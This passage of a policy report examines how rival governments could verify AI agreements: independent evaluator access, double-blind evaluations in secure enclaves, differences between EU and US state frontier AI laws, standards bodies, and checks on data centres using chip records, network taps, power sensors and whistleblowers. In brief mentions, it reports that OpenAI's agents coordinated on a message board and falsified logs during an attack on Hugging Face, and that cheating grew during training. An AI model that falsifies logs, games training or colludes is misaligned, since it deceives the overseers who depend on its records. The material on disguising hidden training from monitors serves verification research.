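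OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the four groups may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Access alone does not produce useful evidence, though, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues. In the August investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and pieced together the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI reported that complex cheating had become more common during a training run and that training had then reinforced it, but the researchers could neither confirm nor dispute this. The November agreement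 partly closes this gap, since METR's new assessments will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

Another weakness is the small number of researchers. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and a process built over decades. Krell still preferred six people to none, which seems right as long as readers treat the findings as a sample.

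### Who should choose the evaluator?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Leniency is not inevitable, since METR has published awkward findings about the companies it works with. But a foreign government can't know which evaluators would resist the pressure.

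The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse modeled on financial auditing. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job so developers could not choose their own. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a similar rule that companies "can pay but not select". His institute takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models.

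The proposal may come too late. On 3 December the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Illinois will require independent audits of the largest developers from 2028. If the companies choose their own auditors now, a neutral system will have to replace firms that already have contracts. An American clearinghouse would also mainly reassure Americans. China would probably want to choose its own auditors, and no American company is likely to let them work in its offices and read its source code.

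### Keeping both the test and the model secret

Some tests may be possible without that much trust. Usually, a developer won't hand over its model's weights, and an evaluator who tests the model through the developer's own service reveals every question. The questions may then end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. Revealing them is more serious for a government, because its questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks may themselves be secret.

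Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, described a way round this. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected mode of a chip that encrypts everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The test works roughly like this:

1. One side starts the enclave on a cloud computer. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave. Each side compares the fingerprint with the one it expects and goes no further if they differ.
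3. The developer uploads its encrypted weights and the evaluator its encrypted questions, along with the code each needs. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave. The results go to whoever the two sides agreed on beforehand, and the enclave shuts down.

The code was the hard part because it can also contain trade secrets. Each side may black out parts of its code. The evaluator can approve the code without reading those parts because they can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

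*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a first trial in 2024 that involved UK AISI and Anthropic. It used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of biology data. In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Singapore's institute separately tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with private questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The encryption should add less than 5% to computing time. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort.

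The pilot was still far from a test that rivals could use. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small, cheap model that fits on one chip, while a frontier model needs many. Some of Google's code was too complicated to rewrite with approved functions, so AVERI accepted parts that it could not inspect. MINT Research pointed out that Google also owned the cloud computer and ran the service that checked the fingerprint. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

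A double-blind test also does not solve some of the earlier problems. The model may still recognise that it is being tested. The evaluator also needs another way to check that the weights in the enclave are the ones the company uses, because a developer could hide problems by uploading a safer version.

Hardware would also be an obstacle between the United States and China. Trask and colleagues say that the secrecy fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against a user. In the pilot, those companies were Google, Intel and Nvidia, all American. Moving the computer to Singapore or Switzerland would solve the problem of the cloud provider, but a Chinese evaluator would still have to trust American chips with its questions, and an American developer would be unlikely to trust Chinese chips with its weights.

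## Which common standards are needed, and who writes them?

A test that both governments trusted would still be of little use if they disagreed about which models it covered. The hypothetical rule on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP needs shared definitions of a frontier model, a training run, the dangerous capabilities to test for, the incidents developers must report, and adequate security for weights. The EU and three American states have already put some version of each into law or official guidance, so negotiators could start from those.

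Only some areas of AI policy would need common rules. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compared nine areas, using criteria such as whether harm crosses borders and whether companies could escape a rule by moving. It found a strong case for international rules on model evaluations, incident monitoring and the oversight of companies that supply compute, and a weaker or mixed case for data privacy and bias mitigation.

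### Frontier models in four laws

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| **Models below it** | The Commission can designate them | Outside the law | Outside the law | Outside the law |
| **Reportable incident** | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | Four kinds, three of which require actual harm | As in California | As in California |
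| **Usual deadline** | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Reporting duty starts** | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The state laws are alike because New York and Illinois borrowed from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's lawmakers had first passed a definition that also required a model to cost more than $100 million in compute. They then replaced much of their text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three laws a de facto national standard. The federal government has no public equivalent. Its executive order on voluntary testing left the compute threshold to the director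 of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the EU's compute threshold but not California's. The EU threshold is also more flexible. The developer of a model above it can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explained, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

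But the state laws cover more of a company's internal work than the AI Act, which generally excludes research done before a model reaches the market. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, and the biggest developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state laws are probably the better starting point for an agreement about automated AI development.

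### What counts as a training run?

All three states count the compute for the original run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The explanatory recitals of the AI Act also include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the state laws do not mention. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training, and an older model uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate the training data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ by the European method, but only 9 × 10²⁵ on a narrow reading of the state laws, which puts the developer under their limit.

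### Which incidents would governments hear about?

In California, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

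The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this list almost word for word. The European definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quoted, is broader in some ways, since it includes serious harm to the environment and breaches of EU law on fundamental rights. China would be unlikely to accept the part about fundamental rights in a treaty.

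The Hugging Face attack shows how much the American list leaves out. Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents falsified logs, but lawyers could dispute at length whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it in California, 15 days after it realised that its agents were probably responsible. Under the 72-hour rule that starts in New York and Illinois in January, the deadline would have been 23 July.

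Lawmakers in California and New York had considered wider definitions. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. An earlier New York State Senate text required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That wording would suit an alert channel between governments much better, because it allows a warning before anyone is hurt. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models falls in between, because a near miss can oblige a developer to update its risk report even if the developer does not have to report it as an incident.

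### Dangerous capabilities and stolen weights

The states define catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. But each large developer sets its own thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could lead to such harm, so two companies could test the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the law. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the Chinese government is unlikely to accept that exception unless it gets one too.

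Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer must explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and what safety margin it left. The developer must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Officials can compare this material across companies, but there is still no common threshold that models must meet.

The state laws require large developers to publicly describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but set no minimum. The code is stricter, listing security measures and requiring any developer that departs from them to show that its alternative works as well. Developers must also explain how far their security matches international standards or guidance such as *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND that grades protection by the kind of attacker it could stop. If rival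 governments agreed to limit training runs, each side's security would have to be good enough to keep the other's intelligence service from stealing a model, since a thief could skip the training run. Neither government would want to publish how close its companies are to that level.

### Why lawmakers like compute thresholds, and what they miss

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, but it can't measure a model's abilities until there is a model to test. Outsiders can also check the compute figure fairly easily against a site's chips and electricity use. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, favoring definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. The department will struggle to find a measure that meets those criteria better than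 compute.

But compute is only a proxy for danger. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* compares such proxies to speed limits, which are far easier to enforce than an instruction to drive safely, although people can drive safely above the limit and dangerously below it. Sometimes a party exploits the gap between the proxy and the danger. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were never legally "in orbit". The two countries did not agree on a better definition until 1979.

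Better algorithms do similar damage without anyone cheating. Suppose they halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, and that a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today to plan a serious cyberattack. In two years a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 2.5 × 10²⁵, well below the American threshold. In four years it would need about 6 × 10²⁴ and would be below the European one too. (The same trend would make a secret training site smaller and harder to find.)

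Training compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses after training. Yet UK AISI got much better results from GPT-5.5 in a hacking test just by letting it work for longer. The EU code partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to update a model's risk report if more inference compute, further training or new tools materially change what the model can do. A developer that plans to market the changed version must update the report first. These requirements apply only to models that already count as posing systemic risk.

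A fixed threshold will also cover more ordinary models over time. Only a handful exceed 10²⁶ FLOP now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring. Many of those will presumably be well behind the frontier by then. Their growing number is a reason to raise the threshold, although the increasing danger from small models is a reason to lower it. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The figure was still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 text.

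A compute threshold still works reasonably well as a trigger for testing, as long as someone can also order tests of a suspicious model that falls below it. The Commission has that power in the EU, but nobody has it yet in an agreement between the United States and China.

### From a draft to something binding

In the United States, a technical standard can begin as a "zero draft", which the standards agency NIST writes with outside contributors and then passes to a private standards body. In May 2026, NIST reorganised its AI consortium and assigned one of six task groups to write zero drafts on testing, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Another group is writing templates for documenting models and evaluations. In February 2026, CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards for agents, including ways to identify them. A reliable way to identify agents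 would have saved time in July, when OpenAI took a week to realise that the agents in Hugging Face's systems were probably its own.

Work on a standard often moves next to the joint AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. National bodies send experts, comment on successive drafts and vote. To pass, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The process commonly takes about three years. American and Chinese bodies both vote there, so it is one of the few places where the two countries already negotiate technical text on AI line by line. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. A company can meet it regardless of what its models can do.

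Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed an April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, which the Commission had requested in May 2023. By October 2025 they were taking emergency measures to finish most of the work by late 2026. The EU has since postponed the legal duties that the standards were meant to support, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. None of these standards covers frontier models. For frontier models, the Commission appointed independent experts, who wrote the safety chapter of the code of practice in nine months, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers may rely on the voluntary code until a formal European standard replaces it.

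A finished standard can acquire binding force in several ways:

- **Law.** Large developers in California must explain how they use national and international standards in their published safety frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each failure to follow their own framework. A company that writes a voluntary standard into its framework therefore makes it enforceable. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised standard gets the benefit of the doubt about its compliance.
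- **Procurement.** A government can refuse to buy from companies that do not meet a standard. This would matter most to developers that want defence contracts.
- **Trade rules.** Members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations for goods on international standards where these exist. That could help with AI chips, but a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, which the rule does not cover.

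Under the state laws, agencies may let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict. If the federal government agreed on a strict enough definition of an incident with other governments and put it into federal guidance, the states could accept it without passing new laws. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits as rigorous as its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

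### Who should lead?

American policy favours having companies write the standards. Companies know the systems best, and the major developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required it, as California's legislators acknowledged when they made the frameworks compulsory. The legislators did so because not every developer reported consistently or fully enough. A government can fix that by compelling reluctant developers to take part.

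Formal standards bodies can offer rival countries an equal vote, but they can take three years to write a standard, which is a long time in AI. A token limit that government testers chose for a joint exercise in 2025 was far too low by the following year. Supporters of formal standards can reasonably reply that methods change more slowly than numbers, so ISO could standardise how to count training compute or record a test while governments revised the thresholds every few months. This works only if governments revise them, and the EU's unchanged threshold gives some reason to doubt that they would.

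A slow process also favours companies that can afford to pay staff to sit on committees for years. The existing texts give little support to the suspicion, raised by critics of the July letter, that large companies wanted rules that would keep newcomers out. The heaviest state duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and smaller firms can give less detail under the EU code. A more plausible concern is that large firms will get rules that are easy on themselves. Developers already benefit from setting their own danger thresholds and not having to report most near misses, although the published amendments do not show who asked for the narrower wording.

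The usual reply is that nobody outside the companies knows enough to write the rules alone, which is largely true of rules about measurement. MeriTalk (2026) reported that NIST's consortium has more than 280 members, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI but also nonprofits and state and local governments. Engineers from rival firms can catch one another's attempts to rig a method for counting FLOP. But the companies' expertise gives them no special claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. The EU's use of independent experts suggests that officials can draw on industry knowledge without letting companies write the rules.

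The Chinese government would have reason to distrust definitions that began in a consortium of American companies, just as the US government complains about Chinese companies' influence in international bodies. The two governments could shorten the argument by agreeing on a few definitions first, starting with how to count a training run, and then sending the text to ISO.

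## How could inspectors check what known data centres are doing?

Suppose the two governments agree on how to count a training run, and a Chinese company declares that one of its data centres spent last month on a permitted run and on serving customers. An American inspector would want to check this, but, as with safety tests, the company won't hand over its code, data or weights. It could offer a log of its chips' activity instead, but the inspector would then have to trust hardware and software that the company controls. A Chinese inspector in Virginia would face the same two problems.

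Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, broke the inspector's job down into four questions:

- Did the host really run the work it declared?
- Does that work obey the rules?
- Did the same data centre run anything else?
- Does the host have other data centres that it hasn't declared?

A system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a host that wants to cheat will exploit whatever inspectors are worst at detecting. Finding undeclared sites takes different methods from checking declared ones. Even at a declared site, the checks the paper proposes are meant to catch only violations large enough to occupy thousands of high-end chips for months.

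The paper describes six layers of verification, any one of which could in principle be enough to answer all four questions. They are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors combined with re-running some of the work, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

### Chips that record their own work

Many AI chips already have some form of secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. For verification, that software would record which code, data and model went into each job, then sign the record with a secret key inside the chip so that the host couldn't alter it. If the chip also counted its records, inspectors would notice if one was missing. They could test the records inside a secure enclave, like the one in the double-blind evaluations described earlier, without seeing the host's secrets.

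This layer gives the most detailed view, but inspectors have to trust the chip. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced secure enclaves, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the current ones would withstand an attack by a determined state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and related security features. Engineers usually can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each side would also have to trust the other's chips, which is the same problem as with double-blind tests.

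Some researchers also want the hardware to enforce the rules. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to a chip that reports or limits how the chip is used. The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which called the devices conceptual, describes a design in which each chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer and keeps the chip within agreed limits. A companion study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers hardware that manufacturers would build into new chips and hardware that engineers could add to existing ones.

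Whoever controlled a lock like this could also use it to shut down another country's AI industry, so supporters would require several parties to approve any shutdown. The work has had little funding so far. Grants for flexHEG research totalled $4.1 million in 2024, about the price of 137 H100s.

### Taps on the network

The chips in a large training run constantly exchange data. A network tap copies a sample of this traffic, and inspectors compare it with what the declared job should produce. Because the tap is separate from the chip, the two sides can agree on a simple, open design, take some taps apart to check them, and add the rest to existing data centres.

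A link between two AI chips can carry about a terabyte a second, enough to fill an ordinary hard drive almost immediately, so a tap can keep only a small sample of the traffic. These links are also proprietary and hard to modify. The links between servers are about ten times slower and easier to tap, but tapping them reveals less of the computation. The host would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or give inspectors the key. Even with good samples, nobody yet knows how to prove that a cluster ran only the declared program.

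*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping the connection between the data centre and the outside world. A device would compute a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, and the host would keep the originals. Later, the inspectors would pick fingerprints at random, and the host would have to produce the matching originals in a secure facility, where computers would check that the declared model produced the recorded outputs. An optical splitter on the inspectors' line would show the host exactly what the inspectors received, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor.

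If a fraction f of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, the inspectors have a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is. They would need about 32,000 checks to have the same chance of catching a host that misreports 0.01%.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They think a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the building, but it wouldn't stop the job from running. A company could get around it by having its AI systems do research inside the building and leaving the results there, at least until it used the new model to serve customers.

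### How would inspectors re-run part of a job?

Inspectors can also test a declaration by repeating some of the work. They would do this on a trusted cluster, a fairly small group of computers that the inspectors supply and operate in a building where the host controls everything that leaves. For a training run, the check could go like this:

1. During training, the host regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. It also keeps the code and data that it used between one checkpoint and the next.
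2. The host gives the inspectors fingerprints of these files, so that it can't change them later.
3. The inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. The trusted cluster loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair and repeats the training with the declared code and data.
5. It compares the result with the later checkpoint. Small differences are normal, because the same chips can give slightly different results each time, but a large one suggests a false declaration.
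6. Further tests look for records that the host made up. For example, the host has to show that it chose the starting weights and the order of the data at random, and each checkpoint should show signs of having memorised the data it saw most recently.
7. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints, and the host has faked 50 of them. If the inspectors repeat 60 segments, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), using 6% of the computing the original run took. But if the host has faked only one segment, their chance falls to 6%. The inspectors therefore also need tests that use little enough computing to run on every segment.

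The same method works for inference, where inspectors repeat a random sample of requests. It works less well for reinforcement learning, because the model often generates its own data during training, so the host can't put the data in a random order beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data instead. The gap is significant because OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning stage twice in 2026. Researchers have also done only limited experiments on whether the tests in step 6 catch a determined forger.

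### What would a mathematical proof cost?

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted cluster. It lets a host prove that a particular computation gave a particular result without revealing the weights or data. The inspector can check the proof in seconds and doesn't have to trust anyone's chips.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving that a model with 13 billion parameters (individual weights) processed one text of about 2,000 tokens takes close to 15 minutes. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If that ratio held for a full training run, proving a one-month run would take about 83 years on the same hardware. Memory is another limit. In the paper's measurements, a fine-tuning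 proof for a 13-billion-parameter model was too big for a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory and needed one with 80.

The computing power these proofs need could fall a lot. Xia and colleagues list one company's claim that it can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on a single H100, but the claim comes from the company's own blog. Another kind of proof shows only that the finished model performs as well as the host says, so the computing power it needs doesn't grow with the length of the training run. It would be less useful to an inspector who wants to know how the host trained the model.

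Even if proofs required no extra computation, they would show only that the host did the declared work correctly, not that its chips did nothing else.

### Accounting for the rest of the computing

To rule out secret work at a declared site, inspectors can estimate how much computing the site did in total and subtract the work they have confirmed. The estimate would rely on sensors that measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Engineers could attach these sensors to existing equipment.

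A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed can do about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, which is the limit in the hypothetical rule. If inspectors can account for 90% of that, the host could still hide 10²⁵ FLOP a month and would pass the limit in ten months. With ten such sites, it could pass the limit in one month. The accounting therefore has to be more precise for countries with more declared computing power.

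High precision will be difficult because there is no simple way to convert power use into a number of operations. A chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of its capacity, depending on the job and how well its software is written. Inspectors would have to work out how fast each declared job should run and how much power it should draw. They would also need to examine the software, because a host could declare inefficient software to hide other work. For small margins of error, they might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

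### What did the experiments of 2026 find?

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of whether a chip that is supposed to be answering requests is secretly training a model. Three teams measured real chips in 2026, and a fourth simulated a data centre.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a program to recognise AI training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Collecting these readings once a second doesn't slow the chip or reveal the model or data. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to groups of eight data-centre chips, then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the program. They tested it on each of 20 families of disguise without having shown it that family before, and it recognised at least 90%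 of the training in 15 of them. But the readings pass through software that the host controls, so the method works only if protected hardware keeps the host from faking them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, the H100's successor. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, plus 680 of disguised training. Training stood out mainly because the step that updates the weights causes a short, distinctive change in power. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

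Both programs had learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded only permitted work on an H200 and had the monitor flag anything that looked different, so inspectors would not have to guess how a host might cheat. Over a full test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds.

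In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter on a data centre's power supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. A meter that takes two readings a second can follow this rhythm even when the rhythm drifts. The researchers also tested eight ways of hiding it.

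| | Evidence | Training without disguise | False alarms | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Measured, nine chip models | 98.2% of all work classified correctly | 3.06% | 43–87% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Measured, one H200 | 97% of all work classified correctly | Among the 3% of errors | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | Measured, one H200 | At least 99.9% caught | 0.6% when answering requests, 0.1% when idle | At least 99.9% caught |
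| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated | At least 96% caught in five minutes | 1% | Up to 73% of five-minute periods missed; at least 87% of runs caught within a day |

Deliberate concealment therefore considerably lowers the detection rate in a single short reading, in some cases to about half. But a training run lasts weeks, which gives inspectors many more chances to detect it. Concealment can also greatly increase the compute a run needs. In small training experiments, the strongest disguise from the simulation required 93–267% more compute for the same result. At that rate, a run that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take between 1.9 × 10²⁶ and 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

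Inspectors should expect worse results in practice than those in the table. None of the measurements involved more than eight chips at once, and Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than any frontier model. The data-centre figures depend on how realistic the simulated power is, and other kinds of work with a similar rhythm would also set off the meter. The researchers invented the disguises themselves, whereas a government could employ hundreds of engineers for years to defeat one monitor. The field is also small. Baker and Kulp are the first two authors of the six-layer paper as well, and Rahman works at MIRI. Rahman and Tajdari have invited others to try to beat their program, which is probably the quickest way to find out how good it is.

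One weakness of Kimpson's method is that inspectors have to record the permitted work on the host's own chips. When the recordings left out idle chips, the monitor almost always raised an alarm while chips were idle, so the mistake was obvious. But another faulty set of recordings made the monitor miss all 188 episodes while raising no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors could discover this fault by deliberately running some training to test the monitor, which flagged it only 0.17% of the time instead of 100%. Even that test can miss some kinds of tampering.

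A perfect detector of training would still miss automated research that runs as inference, and so would a limit on training size. A thousand AI agents designing the next model might look much the same on a power meter as a thousand agents working for customers. To tell them apart, inspectors would probably have to examine a sample of the requests and answers on a trusted cluster.

### Ten false alarms a day

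If inspectors check 1,000 clusters every day with a test that has a 1% false-alarm rate, and nobody is cheating, they will get about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year.

Suppose one of the clusters is hiding a training run, and the test has an 87% chance of catching it each day. Inspectors would get about 11 alarms a day, each with only an 8% chance of being real. If they can lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, as in the simulated day-long test, they would get about two alarms a day, each with a nearly 50% chance of being real.

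Chip-level monitors make the problem worse. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips in the same job raise an alarm together, because a large hidden run would affect all of them.

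Repeating the test helps if the false alarms are random. If two independent tests each have a 1% false alarm rate, both would wrongly flag the same one of the 1,000 clusters only about once every ten days. But an honest company whose software has an unusual power pattern will set off the same test every morning. A different kind of check, such as re-running some of the company's declared work, is therefore more useful than repeating the power test.

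How inspectors respond to alarms matters as much as how many alarms they get. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first request an explanation, then escalate to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt of the cluster and finally partial penalties. A well-staffed inspectorate could handle ten requests a day, but the agreement would soon end if alarms led to ten halts a day. Inspectors can reduce false alarms by making the test less sensitive, as long as they still catch enough violations to deter cheating.

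### Asking the people who work there

The remaining three layers depend on how hard it is to keep many people quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 named 529 and Google's on Gemini named 1,254. Any of these contributors, or the people who build and maintain the data centres, might reveal a violation.

A whistleblower programme could show employees some of what their employer had declared, have them meet inspectors regularly in person, and offer anonymity and financial rewards. Interviews can help even if no employee wants to talk, because people who are lying together may contradict one another. For both the meetings and the interviews, the two sides could agree on a short list of permitted questions to protect trade secrets. Intelligence agencies can gather information without the host's consent, and nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from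 them.

These methods are the closest to ready, since none of them needs new technology. They also protect the technical layers, because tampering with sensors or changing a chip's design usually takes several people. One specialist told the RAND researchers that many employees of a chip manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design.

How well they would work against a government is much less certain. A state could restrict a secret project to a few people it had vetted and kept under surveillance. In either the United States or China, an engineer who told foreign inspectors about such a project might go to prison for espionage unless the agreement protected whistleblowers and both governments honoured it.

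Automation will probably weaken these layers further, because the more of the research AI systems do, the fewer people a company needs for a secret project and the fewer could report it. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will remain, such as managers and construction workers. They also raise the possibility of requiring companies to train the AI systems that do their engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could secretly remove that training, but whoever removed it could become a whistleblower.

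## How could undeclared chips and research be found?

Every check on a declared data centre is useless against one that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that wherever there is enough computing power to break an agreement, someone has to monitor it. They divide the work into three tasks:

- keeping monitored sites within the rules;
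- tracking new chips from the factory, so that all of them end up at monitored sites;
- finding existing chips that are outside monitored sites.

By one count, eight published proposals together contain 15 kinds of measure for monitored sites, 11 for new chips and only eight for hidden ones.

### Why would the search for hidden chips fail first?

If better algorithms let 1,000 chips do what used to take 10,000, inspectors at a monitored site could still watch every chip and, in the worst case, cut the power to the whole building. Tracking new chips would also still work, because it follows each chip individually, regardless of how many a violation needs. Both tasks would cost more, because more companies and governments could break the agreement.

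Hidden chips become harder to find because the site is now a tenth of the size, uses a tenth of the power, employs fewer people and looks like many more ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this search to become impossible before the system's other tasks do. They think the rest of the system would then monitor only the computing power that owners chose to reveal.

That seems right, but the paper is too confident about the other two tasks. It treats them as solvable because governments could, as a last resort, shut down a data centre or stop chip production. A government might refuse to do either, and the paper deliberately leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. It also doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

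### Following chips from the factory

Very few companies can make the parts and machines needed for frontier AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the supply of that memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

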